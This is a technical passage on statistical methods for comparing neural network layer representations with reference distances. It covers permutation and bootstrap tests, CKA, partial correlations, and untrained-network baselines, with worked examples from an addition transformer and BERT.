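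When the items have a natural order, the researcher can shift them instead of shuffling them. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which compares models of EEG recordings, rotates the sequence of time windows by every possible amount, so neighbouring windows stay together except where the end meets the beginning. Rotating the numbers 0 to 127 this way gives 127 shifted versions and a smallest possible p-value of 1/128. Shifting is a stricter test than shuffling, although joining 127 to 0 makes one artificial jump.

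### Testing many layers

Readers of a layer profile tend to look at its peak, which can pass a significance test by chance. If 12 layers were independent and unrelated to the reference distance, at least one would pass a 5% test 46% of the time. With 32 layers, this would happen 81% of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true rates are lower, but the number of layers alone isn't enough to calculate them.

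The permutation test can account for choosing the layer with the highest correlation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this for comparisons between two models by applying the same shuffle to every layer before taking the maximum. For a layer profile, the researcher shuffles the reference distances once, correlates them with each layer's distances, and keeps the highest correlation. After repeating this many times, the researcher compares the real peak with the shuffled peaks. If the profile covers several reference distances or pooling methods, the researcher should take the maximum over those too.

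A significant peak shows that some layer is related to the reference distance. Testing whether layer 3 really scores higher than layer 4, or value distance higher than token distance, also requires an estimate of how much the difference between the two correlations would vary.

### Resampling items and training runs

The bootstrap estimates how much the difference between the two correlations would change with another sample of inputs. The researcher draws 128 items from the original 128 with replacement, recomputes both correlations, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the resulting differences is the estimate. Some items appear more than once in each draw, and the distance between an item and its own copy is zero in every matrix. Schütt and colleagues leave out these pairs, which would otherwise raise every correlation.

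They developed their methods for brain research, where results vary with both the people and the stimuli. In a simulation, they took two models that predicted brain responses equally well over 1,000 stimuli and compared them on a small sample of those stimuli. Using tests that allowed for variation between people but not between stimuli, they found one model better in up to 60% of cases. The rate rose with the number of people, because adding people only makes it more certain which model does better on the chosen stimuli.

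With transformers, training runs from different random starting weights can take the place of people. Resampling both runs and inputs overestimates the uncertainty, because the variation specific to one run on one set of inputs enters three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining three bootstrap variances:

$$\sigma^2 \approx 2\left(\sigma^2_{\text{runs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{inputs}}\right) - \sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

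In their simulations, the bootstrap was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 stimuli. For a handful of runs on fixed inputs, they recommend a t-test across runs instead, and few researchers train as many as 20 networks. Maltoni and Ferrara's correlation of 0.889 comes from a single network, so resampling its inputs could show how much the correlation depends on them but not whether another run would have the same peak. The same limit applies to any large language model that exists in only one trained version.

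With several runs, the researcher can also estimate how high a correlation could reasonably be. The researcher averages the distance matrices of all runs but one and correlates the average with the matrix of the remaining run. If this gives about 0.7, a reference distance that reaches 0.65 accounts for nearly everything the runs have in common. Schütt and colleagues call this limit a noise ceiling. They consider comparing a correlation with the ceiling and with the scores of rival hypotheses more informative than testing it against zero, a test most hypotheses pass because very similar inputs tend to be close together in any representation.

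### A perfect circle can score near zero

A low correlation is even easier to misread than a high one. Suppose a layer places numbers evenly around one full circle. A number's position then gives its value exactly, except at the two ends of the range, which share a point. Yet the correlation between straight-line distance and numerical difference is only about 0.63. If the numbers wind around the circle $k$ times, the correlation falls to about $0.63/k^2$.

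To derive this, let the numbers be uniform between 0 and 1, and let $d$ be the difference between two of them. Small differences are more common than large ones: $d$ has density $2(1-d)$, mean 1/3 and variance 1/18. On a circle of diameter 1, the straight-line distance between the two states is

$$s = |\sin(\pi k d)|$$

This has mean $2/\pi$ and variance $1/2 - 4/\pi^2 \approx 0.0947$, whatever the number of turns. For one turn, the covariance of $d$ and $s$ is

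$$\int_0^1 2d(1-d)\sin(\pi d)\,\mathrm{d}d - \frac13\cdot\frac2\pi = \frac{8}{\pi^3} - \frac{2}{3\pi} \approx 0.0458$$

and the correlation is

$$r = \frac{0.0458}{\sqrt{0.0556 \times 0.0947}} \approx 0.63$$

For $k$ turns, cut the range of $d$ into $k$ equal stretches. In each one, $s$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back in the same way, so only the average of $d(1-d)$ over the stretches matters. At a fraction $u$ of the way through each stretch, that average is

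$$\frac{1}{6}\left(1-\frac{1}{k^2}\right) + \frac{u(1-u)}{k^2}$$

The first term is constant, so it adds nothing to the covariance. The second term is the curve for a single turn divided by $k^2$. The covariance therefore shrinks by a factor of $k^2$ while both variances stay the same, so the correlation for five turns is $0.63/25 \approx 0.025$. The formula assumes a very large set of numbers. For 128 evenly spaced numbers, the correlation for five turns is only about 0.003.

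Using ranks barely helps, because the two sets of distances are ordered differently. The same calculation for Spearman's coefficient gives $0.75/k^2$. On a full circle, once two numbers are more than half the range apart, their points get closer together as the difference between the numbers grows. A quarter of all pairs are this far apart.

On a half circle, the straight-line distance grows all the way to the far end and levels off only for the largest differences, which few pairs have. Spearman's coefficient is then 1 and Pearson's about 0.99, so the analysis can hardly distinguish a half circle from a straight line.

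A circle with five turns gives the number's exact place within its fifth of the range, much as a last digit gives a number's place within its group of ten. Five numbers share each position, but other circles could show which fifth the number is in. Some trained networks use circular codes, so a correlation near zero is not good evidence that a layer lacks numerical structure.

### CKA, nearest neighbours and information imbalance

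Other measures look at different aspects of the same arrangement. Linear CKA starts with dot products instead of distances. Subtract the average hidden state from every hidden state, let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of states $i$ and $j$, and compute $L_{ij}$ in the same way from the reference values. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2\,\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

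Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) ranges from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the directions in which the hidden states vary most. Its main weakness is that unrelated representations can score high by chance when they have more coordinates than there are inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that this chance score grows with the ratio of coordinates to inputs. It is about 0.88 for two unrelated random representations with 960 coordinates each and 128 inputs. The problem is much smaller when the reference is a single number per input, but a permutation test is useful in either case.

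Neighbour overlap ignores large distances. For each input, it takes the $m$ nearest inputs in each space and computes the share that appears in both lists. The share expected by chance is $m/(n-1)$ for $n$ inputs, or about 0.08 for ten neighbours among 128, regardless of the number of coordinates. The measure can be too strict, because with $m = 10$ an input that ranks tenth in one space and eleventh in the other counts as a miss. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, suggest that this is why overlap between translated sentences in DeepSeek-V3 never exceeded about 0.4.

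Information imbalance uses ranks and has a direction. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, introduced it to find out whether one distance can predict another. For each input $i$, find its nearest neighbour $j^*(i)$ in space $A$, then look up that neighbour's rank by distance from $i$ in space $B$:

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^B_{i,\,j^*(i)}$$

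Here $N$ is the number of inputs. A value near 0 means that inputs close in $A$ are also close in $B$, and a value near 1 means that closeness in $A$ doesn't help predict closeness in $B$. Comparing the two directions can show that one space contains the other's information but not the reverse. For example, a number from −127 to 127 determines its square but can't be recovered from it, because squaring removes the sign.

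Hidden states that go around a circle five times as the value increases give the same kind of asymmetry. For a thousand random numbers, the imbalance from value to hidden state is about 0.01, because numbers close in value have neighbouring states. The imbalance from hidden state to value is about 0.96, because a state's nearest neighbour usually lies on another turn. The low imbalance from value to hidden state shows that the layer varies smoothly with value, although the correlation of 0.025 suggests that the two are unrelated.

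Linear regression instead predicts the number from a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. This table compares the measures for a very large set of numbers. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the numbers that regression explains.

| Arrangement | Pearson | Spearman | CKA | Regression ($R^2$) | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half circle | 0.99 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 |
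| Full circle | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.61 | about 1 |
| Five turns | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.2 |

Only neighbour overlap detects the full circle. Regression fails on five turns when it is used to predict the number itself. It would succeed perfectly if it predicted the sine and cosine of the angle for five turns, but the researcher would have to guess the period first.

Acevedo and colleagues tested these measures on artificial data, using Spearman's coefficient for RSA. They compared random vectors of 100,000 coordinates with shorter vectors that kept only some of those coordinates. CKA was close to 1 even when the shorter vectors kept a small fraction, while the other measures still distinguished small fractions from large ones. In DeepSeek-V3, when they joined the hidden states of 20 tokens end to end, CKA was very high in the first layers and the rank-based measures were not.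 They suspect that this is an artefact of the joined vectors having 143,360 coordinates. A layer profile computed with CKA on joined hidden states could therefore start high because of the number of coordinates, regardless of the text.

### Regression or distances?

In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used simulated data to test whether regression or RSA more often picks the right hypothesis from two.

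They generated a response to each of 200 stimuli from 20 features, then made a rival set by replacing five of the features with new ones that had similar correlations. Each method scored both sets against the same response, and it was correct if the true set scored higher. Regression predicted the response directly. RSA compared distances between the stimuli's features, either correlation or Euclidean, with differences between responses. These are the shares of correct choices over 1,000 repetitions, with Pearson correlations for RSA:

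| How the response arose | Regression | RSA, correlation distance | RSA, Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 94.2% | 91.6% | – |
| Position in the features' geometry | 97.1% | 99.0% | 85.4% |
| The same position, passed through an S-shaped curve | 95.9% | 99.0% | 83.4% |

Regression and correlation-distance RSA did not differ significantly in the first two rows, though RSA did better on the second task when there was more noise (91.2% against 78.0%). But Gao and colleagues computed the position from correlation distances, which gives that version of RSA an advantage. With Euclidean distance, the advantage disappears. The choice of distance mattered more here than the choice between regression and RSA.

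Another of their simulations is closer to a transformer, whose hidden states contain a lot of information unrelated to any one property. When they raised the correlations from 0.2 to 0.8 among the ten features that had no effect on the response, regression's accuracy hardly changed, but that of correlation-distance RSA fell from 91.6% to 76.1%. Regression can ignore irrelevant features, as it did in Chrupała and Alishahi's experiment, but RSA can't. But a hidden state usually has more coordinates than there are inputs, so an ordinary regression would fit any set of numbers perfectly. The researcher therefore has to penalize large weights and judge the predictions on inputs left out of the fitting.

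Gao and colleagues also tested whether word frequency or emotional tone better explains how quickly people recognize 4,026 English words. Frequency is known to have a large effect, and it scored higher than emotional tone with every method. With correlation distance, the RSA score was only 0.07 for frequency and 0.03 for emotional tone. With Euclidean distance, the scores were 0.32 and 0.02. Despite the small correlations, frequency still scored higher with correlation distance in 99% of random samples of 500 words. In samples of 50 words, it did so only 73% of the time, compared with 98% for Euclidean distance and 99% for regression.

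Raising the correlation doesn't necessarily make the choice between feature sets more reliable. In simulated brain scans with little noise, Gao and colleagues fitted weights to the features before computing RSA. The true feature set's score on held-out stimuli rose from 0.37 to 0.62, but the rival set's rose almost as much, from 0.33 to 0.59. When the noise was stronger and correlated between neighbouring parts of the scan, fitting weights reduced the share of correct choices from 72.8% to 67.6%.

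## Controlling for the inputs and for untrained networks

A permutation test can show that a layer's distances are related to a reference distance, but not that training contributed to that relationship. Hidden states keep much of the arrangement of the inputs even when the weights are random, so an untrained network may pass the same test if the reference distance is related to how similar the inputs look.

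### Why random weights preserve distances

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows, whose entries are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/m$. For two inputs $x$ and $y$, the average squared distance after the layer equals the squared distance before it:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx-Wy\rVert^2 = \lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

The squared distance is a sum of $m$ independent terms, so it is rarely far from its average. Its relative standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/m}$, which is 18% for 64 rows and 2% for 4,096. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 extends this to sets of points. A number of rows proportional to $\log n/\epsilon^2$ is enough to keep every distance among $n$ points within a fraction $\epsilon$ of its original value, however many coordinates the points originally had.

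Real layers are also nonlinear. *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features* (2021), a tutorial, includes a result that random layers approximately preserve distances and angles even when followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The result goes back to Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), who concluded in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* that distances shrink most between inputs separated by a small angle. In *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, Gulcu and Güngör (2019) agreed that these layers approximately preserve distances but argued that distances shrink least when the angle is small.

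A direct calculation supports Gulcu and Güngör. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, the average squared distance after the ReLU is

$$1-\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

The distance is then 0.71 of the original for very small angles, 0.58 for right angles and 0.5 for opposite vectors. The disagreement hardly matters for correlating distances, because the output distance always grows with the angle. For inputs of equal length, a wide random layer therefore keeps the pairs in nearly the same order, so any rank correlation barely changes.

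Transformers add attention, which also mixes positions. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that attention weights are almost uniform before training, so each position receives roughly the average of the tokens up to that point. Two texts that share many words have similar averages, so an untrained decoder's last hidden state should reflect word overlap.

Li and colleagues also found that untrained networks preserve cosine distances only to a limited extent. They fed unrelated random sequences to an untrained 12-layer model, and the last tokens' hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.46. With only the feed-forward steps it was 0.25, and with only attention it was nearly 0. The activation function treats positive and negative numbers differently, which gives all the outputs a common component, and attention strengthens that component by averaging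 away the rest. Residual connections slow this process. A common component cancels out of Euclidean distances, but it narrows the range of cosine distances.

Untrained networks can also reflect properties of their inputs other than string distance. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) examined why untrained GPT2-XL could predict people's brain responses to sentences. Sentence length and the sentence's position in its passage fully accounted for the result. The first feed-forward step produces outputs with a positive average, so summing over tokens gives a vector that grows with length. The network also reflects position because its untrained position vectors still differ from one another. If distances in such a network correlated with sentence complexity, the correlation might only reflect length.

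### What the arithmetic network starts with

For Maltoni and Ferrara's addition network, we can calculate part of the untrained baseline by hand. Before the first layer, each digit is represented by one of two vectors plus a vector for its position, which is the same for every input. The position vectors cancel when we subtract one input from another, so two inputs that differ in $h$ operand digits lie at a distance proportional to $\sqrt{h}$. This holds for any pair of digit vectors, trained or random.

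Over the 8,128 pairs, $\sqrt{h}$ correlates at 0.991 with token distance and at 0.344 with value distance. After the first encoder layer, the trained network's correlations are 0.990 and 0.358, so we can learn almost nothing about training from its high correlation with token distance. At decoder layer 3, the correlation with token distance is only 0.610. That is harder to get from an untrained network, but we would have to run one to know how much a stack of random layers lowers the correlation.

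### Why neighbouring layers look alike

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so what one layer adds remains after the next unless something cancels it. Jiang and colleagues measured this in DeiT-S, an image transformer, by taking the cosine between one input's hidden states at two layers. The average cosine was higher for layers that were closer together. They also proved that the cosine must rise as the layers get closer if training moves the hidden states along a kind of shortest path. Real networks meet this assumption only approximately.

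A simple model shows what this does to a layer profile. Suppose each layer adds a list of numbers to the squared distances, and this list is unrelated both to the distances already there and to the reference. If the added list has half the standard deviation of the existing one, the layer's squared distances correlate with those of the layer before at

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.5^2}}\approx 0.89$$

The correlation with any reference shrinks by the same factor. If one layer computes a quantity and reaches a correlation of 0.60 with it, the next layer will have about 0.54 and the one after that 0.48, even though neither does anything with the quantity. So we should expect a smooth decline over several layers by default, and the layers in it needn't have a role.

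The addition table sets upper and lower limits on the correlations between layers, because correlations among several lists have to be consistent with one another. Encoder layers 1 and 4 must correlate at 0.93 or more. Decoder layers 1 and 2 can't correlate above 0.82, so the second decoder layer changes the geometry considerably.

The representations in trained language models change a great deal over many layers. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, looked at which texts lie nearest to one another in 24 models. For one news text, none of the ten nearest neighbours at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B were among the ten nearest at layer 30. The residual stream explains why the profile changes smoothly between adjacent layers, but it doesn't force the whole profile to be flat.

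Neighbouring layers are similar, so they also can't be treated as independent observations. Wolfram and Schein tested whether layers at corresponding depths in two models are more alike than layers at different depths. A t-test that ignored the similarity between neighbours gave p-values no higher than 0.0000008. When they resampled blocks of neighbouring layers together, the highest p-value rose to about 0.005. This still supported their conclusion, but the same correction might make a weaker result non-significant.

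### Regressing out input similarity

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) showed that input similarity can badly mislead a comparison between networks. The experiment used ResNets, image networks which have residual connections like transformers. Cui, Kumar and colleagues made two random networks by adding noise to every weight of a trained one, and compared their first layers on 20 images. CKA was higher for these two networks (0.99) than for a pretrained network and a version fine-tuned on similar images (0.95), even though only the second pair shared what they had learned.

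Their correction removes the part of each layer's matrix that the input matrix can predict. With $K$ for the layer's similarities or distances and $K^0$ for those between the raw inputs,

$$\tilde K = K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{ij}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K^0_{ij})^2}$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ is the ordinary least-squares coefficient for a line through the origin. They compute it separately for each network, then compare the two remainders with CKA or RSA as usual. CKA also requires removing negative eigenvalues, because subtracting one similarity matrix from another may not leave a valid one. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

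They then tested whether the correction helps to recognize related networks. They compared a network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, with 50 networks trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, and counted how many pairs scored above the 95% range for random networks. They made the random networks in two ways, by adding strong noise to the weights and by shuffling them. The table gives the share of pairs detected against each, noise first:

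| Block | CKA | Corrected CKA | RSA | Corrected RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 18%, 88% | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | 94%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
| 3 | 0%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 8% |
| 4 | 0%, 28% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 5 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 4% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 6 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 7 and 8 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

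The correction clearly helps in the early blocks, although RSA improves much only in the first two and slightly in the third, and nothing works in the last two. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers differ because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes of images, which would leave little similarity to detect. The correction may instead fail there because it assumes that input similarity has a linear, additive effect. They tested this assumption by including squares and higher powers of input similarity, which barely improved the fit, with a marginal gain in deep layers. That rules out a simple curve, but a deep layer could still depend on the inputs in ways that no function of their overall similarity captures.

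### Partial correlations for the addition table

When we compare a layer with a reference distance instead of another network, partial correlation does the same job. Write $r_{hv}$ for the correlation between hidden-state distance and value distance, $r_{ht}$ for the one between hidden-state distance and token distance, and $r_{vt}$ for the one between the two references. The correlation with value after removing the linear effect of token distance from both lists is

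$$r_{hv\cdot t}=\frac{r_{hv}-r_{ht}\,r_{vt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ht}^2)(1-r_{vt}^2)}}$$

In the addition task, $r_{vt}$ is 0.339. At decoder layer 3, where $r_{hv}$ is 0.889 and $r_{ht}$ is 0.610, this gives

$$\frac{0.889-0.610\times0.339}{\sqrt{(1-0.610^2)(1-0.339^2)}}\approx0.92$$

So controlling for token distance slightly raises the correlation with value. The partial correlation alone is hard to interpret, though, because it describes only the variance that token distance leaves unexplained. Multiplying its square by $1-r_{ht}^2$ gives the share of the total variance that value distance adds:

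| Layer | Value given token | Explained by token distance | Added by value distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder 1 | 0.17 | 98.0% | 0.1 points |
| Encoder 4 | 0.54 | 93.9% | 1.8 points |
| Encoder 6 | −0.07 | 92.7% | 0.0 points |
| Decoder 1 | −0.32 | 92.9% | 0.7 points |
| Decoder 2 | 0.85 | 66.4% | 24.3 points |
| Decoder 3 | 0.92 | 37.2% | 52.6 points |
| Decoder 4 | 0.76 | 55.5% | 25.6 points |
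| Decoder 5 | 0.63 | 64.8% | 14.0 points |
| Decoder 6 | 0.48 | 92.5% | 1.7 points |

At encoder layer 4, value distance has a partial correlation of 0.54 with hidden-state distance after controlling for token distance, but it adds less than 2% to the variance explained. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has begun to compute values. At decoder layer 3, value distance adds about 53 percentage points. Token distance, controlling for value distance, has a partial correlation of 0.72 at that layer and adds 11 points, so some digit structure remains even where the hidden states follow value most closely.

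The negative partial correlation with value at decoder layer 1 can come from the decoder's input alone, so it isn't evidence that the layer represents value in reverse. The decoder receives six operand digits, all except the highest. Among pairs with the same token distance, those that differ in the highest digit tend to be far apart in value, but they differ in fewer of the six digits, so their decoder inputs are closer together. Distances computed from those six digits alone have a partial correlation with value of about −0.66.

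Rounding matters when token distance explains nearly all the variation in hidden-state distance, because the formula then divides one small number by another. Maltoni and Ferrara published their correlations to three decimals, which puts the partial correlation for encoder layer 1 between 0.16 and 0.18. With only two decimals, it could have been between 0.09 and 0.34.

### What token distance doesn't remove

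Token distance counts every digit equally, but a layer may not. Suppose a layer keeps the digits on separate axes, all the same length except the highest digit's, which is about a quarter longer. This layer does not represent value as a quantity, yet its distances correlate at 0.97 with token distance and 0.46 with value distance, nearly the same as encoder layer 4 (0.969 and 0.455). Its partial correlation is 0.59. A small stretch along one digit's axis is therefore enough to explain the encoder's correlations.

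In the middle of the decoder, the distance between two hidden states must depend on more than which digits differ. If it depended only on that, its partial correlation with value couldn't exceed about 0.71, for the same reason that the plain correlation couldn't exceed 0.75. The partial correlations exceed this limit in decoder layers 2, 3 and 4, while the plain correlation exceeded its limit only in layer 3. This strengthens Maltoni and Ferrara's case that several central layers combine digits into something closer to a quantity.

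It would be better to remove the digits one by one. If digit $i$ has an axis of length $w_i$, and $\delta_i$ is 1 for pairs that differ in that digit and 0 otherwise, the squared distance between two hidden states is

$$d^2=\sum_i w_i^2\,\delta_i$$

This is linear in the seven lists $\delta_i$, so regressing squared distances on all seven leaves no residual for any layer of this kind, whatever the lengths of its axes. Squaring the distances also avoids a small error from the curve in $\sqrt{h}$. Without squaring, even the raw digit vectors, whose distances depend only on token distance, have a partial correlation of 0.06 with value.

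However, adding covariates can hide a real relationship. At decoder layer 3, about 26 percentage points of variance could be attributed to either token or value distance, and the partial correlation for value excludes them. If a model's task requires it to preserve a similarity already present in the inputs, controlling for the inputs can remove the similarity the researcher is looking for.

### Random weights as a baseline

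The researcher repeats the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights, using the same inputs, token positions and distance measure. This automatically controls for some of the inputs' influence, because the untrained network's hidden states also reflect whatever the architecture does to the inputs.

There are several ways to randomize a network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the saved starting weights of the Pythia language models. They also drew new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, first for the whole network and then for everything except the trained token vectors. They were studying sparse autoencoders, small networks that break hidden states into features people can try to interpret. In many settings, features from random transformers scored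 about as well as features from trained ones on automatic tests of interpretability. Random networks with matched weights resembled the trained networks more than those with the original starting weights did, probably because training changes the size of the weights.

The trained and random models had similar scores, but their features differed. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. Two networks can therefore get equal scores even if they represent different things.

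Keeping the trained token vectors while randomizing the layers is particularly useful for large language models, since those vectors may already be arranged by meaning or magnitude. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used this baseline to study place names in Pythia-160m. A linear probe on the token vectors explained about 45% of the variance in the places' latitude and longitude before any layer ran, and still explained about 38% after the vectors passed through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones by the end, so they add some information about location, but much less than a comparison with zero would suggest.

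The same work trained probes on BERT's hidden states to tell positive from negative film reviews. Probes on every layer did far better than random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomly reinitialized copies of the model. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the identity of the words.

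These tests use the p-value formula from the permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled orders, so with 20 random networks the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048. Using only one random network is risky because scores vary between them. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested models of brain recordings and found that scores from two random versions of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115.

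Newer language models give similar results. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in single coordinates of hidden states, where a score of 0.5 is chance. Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.801 when trained and 0.608 with random weights. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.844 and 0.679. The random networks scored clearly above chance, but training still made a large difference. The paper attributes the random networks' scores to similarities between token vectors that survive random projections.

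Networks can also agree with each other without having learned anything. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared untrained versions of 79 image architectures and found that they shared dimensions far more often than expected by chance, though they had only the images and some features of their architecture in common.

### Shuffled labels, random outputs and the previous layer

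Shuffling the items in the reference matrix is a much weaker control than randomizing the weights. It destroys any match between inputs and labels, including the match that comes from the strings themselves, so it can't separate learning from input similarity. A layer that only copied the binary digits would correlate with value at about 0.34 and easily pass a permutation test. Shuffling does correct for the high CKA scores that wide representations get by chance, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows.

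The network that Maltoni and Ferrara trained on random answers would be a more informative baseline. However, its decoder receives random answer digits, while the addition network's decoder receives digits of the sum, and this difference alone would change the distances.

A network trained to write a 0 and then copy the first operand would avoid this. On the 128 inputs with equal operands, its correct answers are the same as the sums, so both decoders receive the same digits, but copying doesn't require a notion of quantity. If the copying network also reached 0.889 at decoder layer 3, the peak would not depend on adding. If it stayed below 0.75, the case that the adding network learned to represent quantity would be much stronger.

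The partial correlation can also control for distances at layer $\ell-1$ instead of token distance, which shows what layer $\ell$ adds to the relation with value. For decoder layer 2 of the addition network, this partial correlation is between 0.80 and 0.97, given the limits on how similar the first two layers can be. Most of layer 2's relation to value is therefore new at that layer.

Cui and colleagues tried the same idea when comparing networks. Averaged over all blocks, the share of related pairs that corrected RSA detected rose from about 25% to 38% against noise and from 26% to 45% against shuffled weights. In block 3 the share rose from almost nothing to 100%, but in block 2 it fell from 100% to 44% against noise. They warn that the method discards earlier layers' contributions. A layer that only carries a quantity forward will have a partial correlation near zero, even if the model's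 answer depends on that quantity.

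## What comparisons across layers have found in language models

Researchers often say that a language model's early layers resemble the input, its middle layers represent something more abstract, and its late layers prepare the output. The binary addition network's decoder roughly fits this description. Language models fit it only partly, and the exceptions often come from the choice of items or measure. The studies below used language models from 2024 or earlier, so their results may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

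### Arithmetic expressions, before and after training

Chrupała and Alishahi first tested the method on networks whose tasks they had chosen, so they knew what each one should represent. They trained networks to output an expression's value or its bracketing depth, and another to rewrite expressions with the operator first, so that ((6+2)-(3+7)) becomes (-(+62)(+37)). The rewriting task requires information about the digits and the whole tree structure.

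They fed 2,000 expressions to each network and took the hidden state after the last symbol. They then correlated the cosine distances between hidden states with three reference distances: the difference in value, the difference in depth, and the tree distance based on shared fragments. They repeated the procedure with random weights. The last three columns give their regression variant of the score.

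| Network | Value | Depth | Tree | Value, regression | Depth, regression | Tree, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.23 | −0.33 | −0.01 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Trained on value | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Trained on depth | 0.01 | 0.72 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Trained to rewrite | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

As with value and depth, the network whose task depends most on tree distance has the highest plain correlation with it. That correlation is 0.53, compared with −0.33 for the untrained network, so learning to rewrite expressions raised it by 0.86. Chrupała and Alishahi consider this increase a better estimate of what the network learned than the final correlation.

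They explain the negative starting point by noting that tree distances are mostly high and the untrained network's distances mostly low, but a correlation ignores differences in average level. The length of the expressions is a likelier cause. Every expression longer than one digit ends in a closing bracket, and an untrained recurrent network's state depends mostly on the last few symbols, so the states for long expressions end up close together. But two long expressions tend to share only a small proportion of their tree fragments, so the tree distance between them is large.

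### Why the regression variant can succeed where the correlation is low

For the regression variant, Chrupała and Alishahi picked another 200 expressions as anchors. They computed each test expression's similarity to every anchor twice, once from hidden states and once from the reference. A linear regression with a penalty on large weights predicts the 200 reference similarities from the 200 hidden-state similarities. The score is the correlation between predicted and true similarities for expressions not used in the fitting.

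The cosine similarity between a hidden state $h$ and the hidden state $a_j$ of anchor $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{a_j\cdot h}{\lVert a_j\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

Since the anchors are fixed, each $s_j$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h/\lVert h\rVert$. The hidden states in these networks have 128 coordinates, so 200 such sums are normally enough to reconstruct the direction of $h$ completely. The regression can therefore recover nearly anything a linear probe could, and like a probe it can ignore the rest of the hidden state.

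The same flexibility makes high scores easy to get. For depth, the network trained on value has a plain correlation of only 0.05 and a regression score of 0.55, but the untrained network scores 0.57. The regression score is therefore not evidence that the network learned about the brackets in training. It is probably high because deeper expressions tend to be longer.

### Syntax in BERT

For English, Chrupała and Alishahi used 2,002 sentences from blogs, emails, reviews and other web text, with hand-annotated syntax trees. They replaced every word in the trees with a placeholder so that two sentences could not count as similar just for sharing words. They took the 24-layer BERT's hidden state at the special token that opens each text.

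| Representation | Plain correlation | Regression variant |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Untrained BERT, best layer | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Trained BERT, best layer | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Trained BERT, last layer | 0.16 | 0.59 |

Training matters, since the trained model's best layer beats both baselines on both scores. By the last layer, the plain correlation has halved and is no better than that of simple word counts. The regression score falls much less, from 0.70 to 0.59, so some syntax becomes harder to recover, but the drop in plain correlation exaggerates the loss.

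The scores peak at layers 15 to 22, which are 63% to 92% of the way up the model. Chrupała and Alishahi call these layers "intermediate", which here means little more than that they come before the last layer.

### Meaning first, output label later

*Structure Before Collapse* tests whether hidden states follow what a text means or only which token comes next. Language models' hidden states do reflect similarities in meaning, even though a theory called neural collapse seems to predict otherwise. According to the theory, if a classifier trains for long enough on inputs that each have one correct label, all inputs with the same label should end up at the same point, and the points for different labels should be equally far apart. Distances would then not reflect meaning. The theory seems to apply to language models because nearly every long context in their training data occurs only once,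 with one next token.

The study trained small transformers on artificial languages. In the simplest one, each of 800 contexts consists of an identification number, a word for a shade of red or blue, and a word for a variety of one of four shapes. The model must output the color and shape, such as "red circle", so there are eight labels. One reference counts how many of these two attributes a pair of contexts shares. The other is 1 if the pair has the same label and 0 otherwise.

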